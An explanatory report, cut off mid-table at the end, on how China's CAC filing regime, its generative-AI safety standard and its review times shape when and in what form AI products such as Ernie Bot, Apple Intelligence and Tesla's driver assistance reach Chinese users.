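# How China's cautious regulation shapes which AI products are released, when and in what form

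## What is cautious about Chinese AI regulation, and who decides?

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules for different kinds of service and has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, led most of the rulemaking. Since 2022 the rules have come to cover the algorithms that pick what people see in an app, fake video and audio, chatbots and image generators, and the labels on machine-made content. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to submit it to the authorities before launch and is responsible for its output afterwards. The government also strongly promotes AI, which is one reason specialists disagree over whether to call its regulation strict.

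Regulators have far more control over AI models offered as hosted services than over open-weight models. The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted service, which people use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Others release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The provider of a hosted service can quickly change the model's answers or shut it down, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

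A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Chinese developers work just behind that level. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026.

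### The binding rules since 2022

| In force | Rule | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Regulation on recommendation algorithms | A registry of algorithms; a way for users to turn off personalised recommendations |
| January 2023 | Regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes | Labels on synthetic media; real-name registration for users |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (Interim Measures) | Duties for chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public |
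| 1 September 2025 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | Visible and hidden labels; checks by platforms and app stores |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The law's first article on AI; higher fines |

Each rule reuses parts of the one before. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the registration of generative AI back to the 2022 algorithm registry, from which CAC staff also learned what information was worth requesting from companies. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment analysis compared such tools to scaffolding for later regulations.

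The labelling rules show how detailed Chinese AI regulation can get. The CAC issued them in March 2025 with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) describes the mandatory technical standard that came with them. The English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which a user can see or hear, from implicit ones, which sit in the file's metadata and carry the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms must check uploads for an implicit label and, if they find one, mark the item as AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the item to be AI-generated, they mark it as possibly generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they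 detect traces of generation, they mark it as suspected. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling documents. A provider may supply content without an explicit label on request, provided that it spells out the user's duties and keeps the logs for at least six months.

The AI article in China's Cybersecurity Law places no duty on any company. The legislature added it in an amendment adopted on 28 October 2025, which Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presented as moving AI governance into a basic national security law. The translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reads mostly as a promise of support. Under Article 20, the state will back research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring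 and safety supervision. Other parts of the amendment could hurt an AI provider. A network operator that fails to stop prohibited information faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases (about $1.43 million at the rate the US Library of Congress uses in *China* (2026)), and regulators may close its website or app.

### Signs of caution

A risk-averse regulator accepts later or more limited products in exchange for a smaller chance of harm. Outsiders can rarely observe that preference directly, but they can look for signs of it. They can check whether a product needs approval before launch, whether the provider must prove that it is acceptable or the regulator must prove that it is not, whether the duties are so broad that the regulator decides where they stop, and whether officials will pull a product that people already use.

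In China, a provider gets approval by filing (*beian*) its algorithm or model with the authorities, who enter it on a public list. A generative AI product needs two filings, one with the central CAC for the algorithm and one with the provincial CAC for the service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). The provider must also pass a security assessment, a set of tests and documents, before launch. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang called this arrangement a licensing regime in a 2024 interview with The Wire China, but she also pointed out a large gap in it. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public, so a company can develop a model in its laboratory, or run one for its own staff, without any check on the dangers that arise before a public launch.

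The burden of proof lies with the provider, and the CAC does not first have to show that a model does harm. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* summarises the national standard on generative AI security as requiring providers to vet the sources of their training data, obtain separate consent for sensitive personal data, keep the training environment apart from the live one, harden the model with a bank of test questions and audit their code.

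The duties are broad. The 2022 regulation obliged platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan count among the provisions too vague to enforce. The Interim Measures forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, takes this to mean that developers must both keep politically sensitive data out of training and filter the output. Vague wording can weaken a rule, because nobody can tell when a company has broken it, but it can also lead companies to avoid anything that might break it. Such caution seems more likely on subjects the regulator cares a great deal about, as the CAC does about politics.

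The best-known case of a product being withdrawn is the ride-hailing app DiDi, which listed its shares in New York in 2021 against the advice of Chinese regulators. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove the app, and before the end of the year DiDi announced that it would leave the exchange, as The Wire China recounts. The case did not involve AI, and DiDi's offence was a share listing rather than a harmful product, but it is good evidence that the CAC will remove a service with a mass audience when it thinks the matter is serious enough.

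### Caution about what?

China's rules for public AI services look cautious, but its authorities guard against at least four different dangers, so these rules do not show that China is cautious about AI in general.

Chinese AI regulation is most cautious about politically unacceptable content. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control over such content as the core driver of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main content regulator. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Sheehan wrote after the US–China summit of May 2026, notes that the CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, now chaired by Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi. This gives the CAC a close link to the top leadership. The CAC may worry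 less about chatbots than about social media because, as Singer and Sheehan observe, a chatbot's wrong answer about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a post can spread to millions.

A second danger is harm to users and social order, such as fraud with cloned voices, false information or emotional dependence on a chatbot. The CAC also handles much of this, while the police ministry handles law enforcement. Sheehan finds that over roughly two years the CAC has broadened its focus to include psychological harm and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

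Private disputes go to the courts, which have been more relaxed. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI cases. Its Chinese-language announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), notes that China has not yet passed a dedicated AI law, so judges must work from existing statutes such as the Civil Code. Providers are liable if someone notifies them of infringing output and they fail to act in time, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). This is a much lighter burden than preventing every bad answer.

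An earlier case shows the same leniency. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a user who asked an AI app about university admissions in June 2025. The app gave a wrong campus address, repeated it, and generated a "promise" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang explains that Chinese courts look for fault by the provider. Dang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, quotes the president of the Supreme People's Court on the "margin for error" that innovation needs.

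Chinese officials also worry about losing valuable strategic technology. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, runs the security review of foreign investment. Some controls apply to people, as in the reports Singer and Sheehan collect about DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought China to the frontier in early 2025. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports.

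The last danger is severe misuse or loss of control, for example a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, or a system that people can no longer stop. China has published guidance on this danger but so far has little binding law. Two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the computer emergency centre CNCERT, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It acknowledges that criminals could train malicious versions of open-weight models, but its countermeasure is only to better assess the flaws that such models pass on, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They also stress that the framework is not binding. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that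 it extends to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

All this is more than talk. TC260 drafted a plan of technical standards within four months of the first framework, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China tends to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. Xi also spoke in 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this as a sign of willingness to cooperate, but MIRI is an American institute that campaigns on this risk, and its memo collects encouraging statements. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, says that officials were preparing safety standards in November 2026 that would run from development to deployment, but gives no timetable.

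Caution about one of these dangers does not imply caution about the others. A chatbot can have excellent political filters but weak protection against misuse, and a state can hold engineers' passports while letting their company publish its model weights. Zhang told The Decoder that Chinese AI legislation is strict only on speech and content, and laxer overall than regulation in Europe and the United States.

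### Who settles the conflicts

Since ChatGPT's debut, the NDRC has apparently been responsible for weighing the various dangers against each other across the many offices involved. Sheehan reports that the leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries but never announced the role, and acknowledges that neither the mechanism nor its effectiveness is clear from outside. One visible sign of the role is that the NDRC signed the Interim Measures second, right after the CAC, because the order of signatures reflects rank in the Chinese bureaucracy.

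Two ministries also matter. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote early AI plans and ethics principles, but since a 2023 reorganisation it has mostly advised the leadership on strategy and funded research. MIIT took the lead when the ethics reviews that the science ministry had championed became a regulation in 2025.

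Zhang places the CAC in a pro-regulation camp and the NDRC and both ministries in a pro-growth camp. The first draft of the generative AI rules, released in April 2023, would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. The final text was far milder, which Zhang reads as a win for the pro-growth camp.

Officials' concern for their own careers can also make them very cautious. In the interview with The Wire China, Zhang explains that Chinese regulators answer to the leadership, not the public, so their greatest fear is ending up on the wrong side of a policy shift. Once the leadership signalled a campaign against the big technology firms in late 2020, agencies regulated too harshly, partly to prove their loyalty and partly to protect their jurisdictions. Before that campaign, the same fear had made them too lenient, because strictness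 would have seemed to contradict the leadership's support for the industry. Zhang developed this account from consumer technology firms such as Alibaba and Ant. Applied to AI, it predicts that agencies would go easy on the large companies for as long as the leadership wanted growth. Content is the likely exception, because the CAC's own mission and the leadership's wishes both favour strict control there.

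## What must a chatbot pass before the Chinese public can use it?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must file the algorithm, assess the model against a national standard, submit the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and wait for the central CAC to add the service to a public list. Most of the work goes into showing that the model rarely produces unacceptable content.

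### Which products need approval

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China, so the Guangzhou company can train and test its model, and let its own engineers write code with it, for as long as it likes.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services people could use to spread opinions or organise. The phrase already appeared in the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, but the regulations do not define it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the duty falls on all AI services open to the public, even though a literal reading might exclude, for example, a bot that only converts recipes to metric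 units. The duty covers image generators and APIs, and applies whichever country the model comes from.

### Two filings

The company files its algorithm online. It uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, a signed commitment and its website licence. It then describes the algorithm (data sources, architecture, logic, risk controls) and the product, including how users reach each function. The main document is a self-assessment report that follows a CAC template. Pi and colleagues count seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. Two are for generative AI, and both have sections on model and data security that the template for personalised recommendations lacks.

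Article 24 of the 2022 regulation, quoted in the city of Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, gives a provider ten working days after its service starts to file its algorithm. In practice, a chatbot company can hardly wait that long, because some app stores now refuse new listings without a filing number. The law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services, saying they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

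The second filing is for the model, and officials examine it much more closely than the first. The company also submits its service agreement, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It then goes through several rounds of consultation and testing in person with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage, so the company apparently has no rule to cite if the office asks for more than it expected. They could not observe how officials verify companies' submissions, and they doubt whether the authorities have the capacity to check everything.

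According to Guangzhou's guide, the provincial office passes the application to the central CAC, which publishes the service and its filing number once the filing succeeds. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's officials say they have cut the city's average filing time to two months.

### What the national standard requires

The Interim Measures do not specify how safe a model has to be. Officials first set out requirements in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it as the benchmark on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Many of the companies that have to meet the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu,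 Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek. A research institute of the police ministry also took part.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- **Socialist core values (8 risks).** Incitement to subvert state power; harm to national security or the national image; separatism or damage to social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; and anything else that the law prohibits.
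- **Discrimination (9).** Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and other kinds.
- **Commercial violations (5).** Infringement of intellectual property, breaches of business ethics, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition and other violations.
- **Other people's rights (7).** Harm to physical or mental health, unauthorised use of someone's likeness, damage to reputation or honour, breaches of privacy, misuse of personal information and other infringements.
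- **Failures in sensitive services (2).** Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful content where the service supports medicine, finance, counselling or critical infrastructure, for example.

The numerical requirements start with the training data and end with the model's answers.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
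| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| List of keywords | 10,000 | Updated at least weekly |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 drawn from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 drawn from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
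| Questions that the model should answer | 300 drawn from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

Under the standard, a data source can be a website, a supplier or an open dataset, so a provider that finds 6% of a website's content is illegal or unhealthy has to drop the whole site. Providers may use foreign data but must "reasonably" combine it with domestic data, and the standard gives no ratio.

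Without limits on refusals, a model that declined every question would score 100% on the main test, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. The bank of questions that a model should answer prevents this. It must have at least 20 questions on each of several subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The chatbot therefore has to answer ordinary questions about Chinese politics in acceptable terms. The provider of a specialised model, such as one for medicine, may leave subjects outside the model's field out of this bank, but must then put them among the questions that the model refuses.

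The standard is formally only a recommendation, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. Its main text includes just two of the numbers, the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The others are in an appendix of reference methods. But a company that ignored the standard would have little to show the local CAC, and Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a model. In its introduction, CSET is more doubtful that the stricter parts bind companies in practice, given how fast Chinese companies update their models and how hard they compete.

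### A model close to the pass mark

A sample of 1,000 questions gives only an estimate of how a model behaves, so luck decides some borderline cases. Let *p* be the true share of acceptable answers. If the questions are independent random draws from a very large pool, the number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution, and the model passes with 900 or more:

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), summed over k from 900 to 1,000

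If each answer has a probability *p* = 0.91 of being acceptable, the company can expect 910 acceptable answers out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.91 × 0.09), or about 9. The pass mark of 900 is only about one standard deviation below the expected score. The standard also requires the model to reach 90% in two checks, one by human graders and one by software.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both |
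|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the company draws a separate sample for each check and that people and software grade answers the same way. On these assumptions, a model at 91%, which meets the requirement, still fails at least one check almost a quarter of the time. A company that wants to avoid a failed assessment therefore has good reason to aim for 92% or more, most easily by filtering more strictly. The ceiling on refusals limits how much it can filter, but that check is less precise because its sample has only 300 questions. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of legitimate questions would still pass a little over a quarter of the time.

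Chance matters less if the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, because the sample then covers half of it. A model that handles 91% of the bank acceptably would pass a single check about 95% of the time, and a model at 89% would pass about 9% of the time.

The provider has a lot of control over this test. It writes the question bank, and the quotas for the 31 risks fix only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. It also runs the assessment, and could draw a new sample after a failure. With four independent tries, a model at 89% would have a slightly better than even chance of passing a single check at least once.

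The 90% mark is also an average over all the risks. If a provider included only the minimum number of questions on socialist core values, those questions would make up 400 of the 2,000, or about 200 in a sample of 1,000. A model could get half of them wrong, answer everything else acceptably and still score 90%. It would probably fail the refusal test, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions on the political and discrimination risks. Still, the self-assessment looks fairly easy to pass if a company designs it carefully. The local CAC's own testing may well be harder, but its questions and pass marks are not public.

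### The lighter route for products built on a filed model

Many companies do not train their own model. A travel agency that wants a chatbot on its website, for example, can connect to a model that another company has already filed. The agency then only needs to register (*dengji*) its product with the local CAC office. According to Pi and colleagues, registration is mainly for record-keeping and involves no substantive approval beforehand.

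Guangzhou's guide limits this route to products that directly call a filed model, through an API or otherwise. A company that retrained the model on its own data would presumably need its own filing, although the guide does not discuss the case. The rules on synthetic media also require companies that supply the underlying technology to file their algorithms if the service could sway opinion, as Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

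This arrangement spares small developers most of the regulatory burden, but it ties them to models on the list. An app must display the name and filing or registration number of the model it uses, either prominently or on its product page. An unfiled foreign model has no such number, so a developer who used one could not truthfully meet this requirement.

Shanghai alone had 211 registered products by 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026).

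### After launch

Once the chatbot is running, the company has to screen both what users type and what the model answers. The standard requires the company to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content, and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, for example through an option within four clicks of the main screen.

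Models that run on a phone are harder to supervise because they can work offline. The provider must therefore build a safety module into the device, with its own keyword list and logs, and update the list whenever the phone is online. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that the CAC counted seven such services among the filings of July and August 2026. The CAC counted three more in the following two months.

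The rules are much less precise about new versions of a model. The standard requires the company to repeat its in-house assessment after every "important" update and keep the records, but does not define "important". The company also has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed, which includes the data sources and the architecture. A newly trained model would therefore normally require at least a change of filing. A small adjustment that leaves the filed description accurate seems to require no action.

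A new use can also require a filing. By early November 2026, Apple had completed one to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Public records suggest that model updates rarely lead to a formal change in a filing. The CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on its list. DeepSeek had two entries in the algorithm register by November 2025, and the first dated from June 2024, seven months before its R1 model came out. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that, so most new versions probably reach the public under an existing filing. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, independent researcher Hogue-Spears (2026) warns that retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool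 can give it abilities that the original filing did not cover. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to tighten this part of the system if it starts to worry about very capable models.

### How many services have passed

The first batch of approved models had 11, from Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and others, as Jiemian News reported in *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* (August 2023). The total reached 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 services in 2025. The latest official figures, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered products on 31 October 2026.

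| Date | Filed services | Registered products | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 11 | – | Jiemian News |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| April 2025 | 346 | – | Hogue-Spears |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster. In September and October the authorities registered 224 products, compared with 133 completed filings. About a quarter of all filed services are in Beijing, which had 325 by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

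These totals show that the system can process many applications. But the CAC publishes only the successes, so the totals don't show how many companies failed, gave up or launched a weaker product in order to pass. Subsidies may also have raised the numbers. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which gives companies a reason to file that has little to do with safety.

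### What the public can see

China publishes two lists. The list of generative AI services gives each model's name, the company that filed it, its location and its number, according to DataGuidance's *China: CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services* (2024). The older algorithm register also covers recommendation feeds, search and other systems. In November 2025 it had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and about 87% of the entries concerned generative AI. Tencent had the most, with 33, while 76% of the organisations had only one.

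An entry in the algorithm register lists the algorithm, its category, the company, the product, a short statement of purpose and a number. The authorities do not publish the self-assessment, the keyword list, the test questions or the results. The CAC releases entries in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search the register has to download and combine them first.

Britain has made almost the opposite choice. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to algorithms that central government and some other public bodies use, and it had about 80 records by 2025. Each record explains how a tool works, what data it uses and what risks its owner has identified, and anyone can search them online. But nobody checks the records before publication, and a department can use a tool that has no record. Pi and colleagues describe a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic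 abuse. In its record, the police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment, and the record did not mention that they had put the tool on hold.

The two registers cover different sectors and address different problems, but comparing them shows how little an outsider can learn from a Chinese filing number. A user can confirm from it that a service went through the procedure, but cannot find out whether the model scored 90% or 99%, or on which subjects it did badly.

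### Dangerous capabilities

The security assessment does not test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. None of the 31 risks is about such capabilities. Promoting terrorism and endangering national security are on the list, but these items concern what a model's answers contain, and a provider can meet the 90% mark without measuring how much the model would help a determined attacker. The standard also requires regular checks for hidden backdoors and continuous monitoring for malicious inputs, but those protect the model and its users from attackers.

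*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers commit in advance to safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. For now, developers decide whether to run such tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills but has not published the results.

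Adding these tests would be fairly easy legally. Hogue-Spears argues that China would need no new legal theory, only new standards that define which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence a company must file. The technical work is harder. A grader can decide in seconds whether an answer about Taiwan is acceptable, but measuring how much a model helps with a cyberattack takes specialists and realistic trials.

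## How much does regulation delay AI products in China?

Regulatory review in China seems to delay a domestic chatbot by a few months, usually only once, while some foreign products have waited more than a year. People close to the developers of the newest Chinese frontier models blame American restrictions for the models' late arrival, and Chinese review probably has little to do with it. The evidence is incomplete because the CAC publishes which services pass but not when companies applied.

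### What would count as evidence

The most direct measure of the delay is the time from application to listing. But this covers only the official stage, and a company may have spent months on its test questions before applying.

The time between a model's completion and its public launch would capture the whole delay, but developers rarely announce when a model is finished. Outsiders have to use a substitute, such as the date of a demonstration, though companies sometimes demonstrate models that are far from ready.

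A third approach is to compare one product's launch dates in several countries. A product already on sale in the United States is evidently finished, but it may still need translation, local servers or a local partner before it can launch in China. The gap between the two launch dates is therefore an upper limit on the regulatory delay, unless other evidence shows what caused the gap.

Open-weight models allow an unusually clear test of regulatory delay, because the date a developer publishes the weights can be compared with the date the model appears in its chatbot. DeepSeek did both on the same day when it released R1 in January 2025. Review added no visible delay, presumably because an earlier filing already covered the chatbot. This comparison would miss a delay only if DeepSeek had also held back the weights.

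### Ernie Bot

Baidu, China's largest search company, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened the chatbot to the public 16 days later, on 31 August, which was 168 days after the demonstration.

Regulation almost certainly caused some of that wait. SenseTime, which was in the same first batch of approvals, opened its chatbot on the same day, and the two companies are unlikely to have finished their models at the same time by coincidence.

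Regulation delayed Ernie Bot's public release by at most 168 days, and probably by less. Baidu gave invited users and business customers access in the meantime and kept working on the model, so it might not have opened Ernie Bot to everyone in March even without any rules. Officials were also still writing the rules, with a draft in April and the final text in July, so Baidu had to wait for a procedure that already existed for later applicants.

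### How long a review takes

No national figure for review times is public. The best official numbers come from Beijing, where the average filing time fell from four months to two by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press. City officials credited the drop to one-on-one guidance for applicants.

| Procedure | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | About 40 working days, up to 30 of them for review | AppInChina, undated |
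| Model filing, Beijing, before the new guidance | 4 months on average | Beijing officials |
| Model filing, Beijing, February 2026 | 2 months on average | Beijing officials |
| Model filing, all of China, May 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Tech Jacks Solutions |

The other estimates come from companies that advise on compliance. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* covers the simpler of the two filings, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) covers the model filing. Both firms have some interest in making the process look demanding.

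Beijing's figure of two months and the consultancy's three to six could both be right, because other provinces may be slower and the consultancy may count preparation time that officials leave out. Beijing has also moved some of the work to an earlier stage. According to Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026), the city has set up four "service stations" that explain the rules and check draft applications for free. A city official said in July 2026 that the stations had greatly shortened the filing cycle and reduced its cost, but gave no new average. If officials start counting only after a station has checked the draft, the average could fall by more than the time companies actually wait.

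The number of approvals has risen. Just over 180 models had passed by August 2024, a year after the first 11, or about 14 a month, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). In 2026 the CAC listed 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), and 72 in March and April, according to its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). It listed 133 in September and October, or about 66 a month.

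More approvals do not necessarily mean shorter waits. Queueing theory relates the two through Little's law, which holds for a queue in a steady state:

average wait = number of applications under review ÷ approvals per month

If the whole country took two months to review an application, as Beijing says it does, about 133 applications would be under review at any time in the autumn. Had the queue been just as long in January and February, when the CAC approved 24 a month, the average wait would have been about five and a half months. But the CAC does not publish the length of the queue, and if it was much shorter then, the wait may not have changed. January and February also include the Chinese New Year holiday, which makes the later months look faster.

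Review times have probably shortened in Beijing, which has about a quarter of all filed services. There is too little evidence to tell whether they have shortened in the rest of China.

The delay mainly affects new companies and new services, because most updates seem to go out under an existing filing. A two-month wait for every new model would matter a great deal, since the leading Chinese systems are only about three to eight months behind the American ones.

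### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached American iPhones in October 2024 with iOS 18.1. It reached iPhones in the European Union at the end of March 2025, a delay Apple attributed to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. In China, the features were still not publicly available on 2 December 2026. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that day that they would arrive later that month with iOS 27.3.

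Language explains only the first part of the wait. Apple added support for simplified Chinese in the same update that brought the features to EU iPhones, so a lack of language support can't explain the remaining 20 months or so.

The last five of those months are fairly well documented. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported the approval on 15 July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's partners. Before launching, Apple also needed a permit to add Alibaba's models to iPhones. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relays a mid-October *South China Morning Post* report that the industry ministry had recently granted it. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) carried Tim Cook's confirmation on 15 October. Developers received a test version on 3 November,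 according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). The second permit took up to three months, and the weeks since look like Apple's ordinary testing.

The 15 months before July are harder to explain. ChinaTechNews blames regulation for two years of delay, and writes that Chinese restrictions on foreign AI forced Apple to find local partners. Negotiating with those partners and rebuilding the product around their models must have taken time too, though Apple would not have needed to do either without the restrictions. Officials may also have held up the application for reasons unrelated to the product, such as trade relations with Washington. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without knowing when Apple applied.

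Other phone makers also got approval that summer, when the CAC announced its seven on-device filings. Beijing's officials named assistants from Xiaomi and Samsung, and ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, among those approved alongside Apple's. Apple may have been waiting partly for the CAC to decide how to handle on-device models in general. Its Chinese competitors had an easier wait because they could already build cloud features on approved models.

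Regulation also changed Apple's product. According to MacDailyNews, Alibaba's Qwen replaces ChatGPT for broader questions, image analysis and drafting, and cloud requests go to servers in China instead of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Devices sold in mainland China download a content filter and keep the Chinese version when their owners travel abroad.

The December release leaves out the image generator Image Playground and Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple introduced in June 2026. But Luis A. (2026) pointed out in October, in *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años*, that Siri AI was also missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU, so its absence in China is weak evidence about Chinese regulation in particular.

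### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's driver-assistance software falls outside the chatbot filing system, but it shows how other Chinese regulators treat a finished AI product. The software steers, changes lanes and drives through junctions while the driver supervises. Tesla opened it to all North American buyers in November 2022 under the name Full Self-Driving. In China the company calls it Tesla Assisted Driving, a name it adopted at the regulators' request, according to *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

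In 2021 Tesla built a data centre in Shanghai to keep data from Chinese cars in the country. According to *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026), this was widely seen as groundwork for the software. On 25 February 2025 Tesla sent Chinese buyers a less advanced version for city streets. In March it announced a free one-month trial but stopped it before the month was over. AsiaOne reports that the rollout was on hold until regulators approved it.

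Approval then kept slipping. Zhitong Caijing (2026), in *等了五年迎关键进展*, and 林 together give the following targets:

| Date of the statement | When Tesla expected approval |
|---|---|
| 2024 | By the end of 2024 |
| November 2025 | February or March 2026 |
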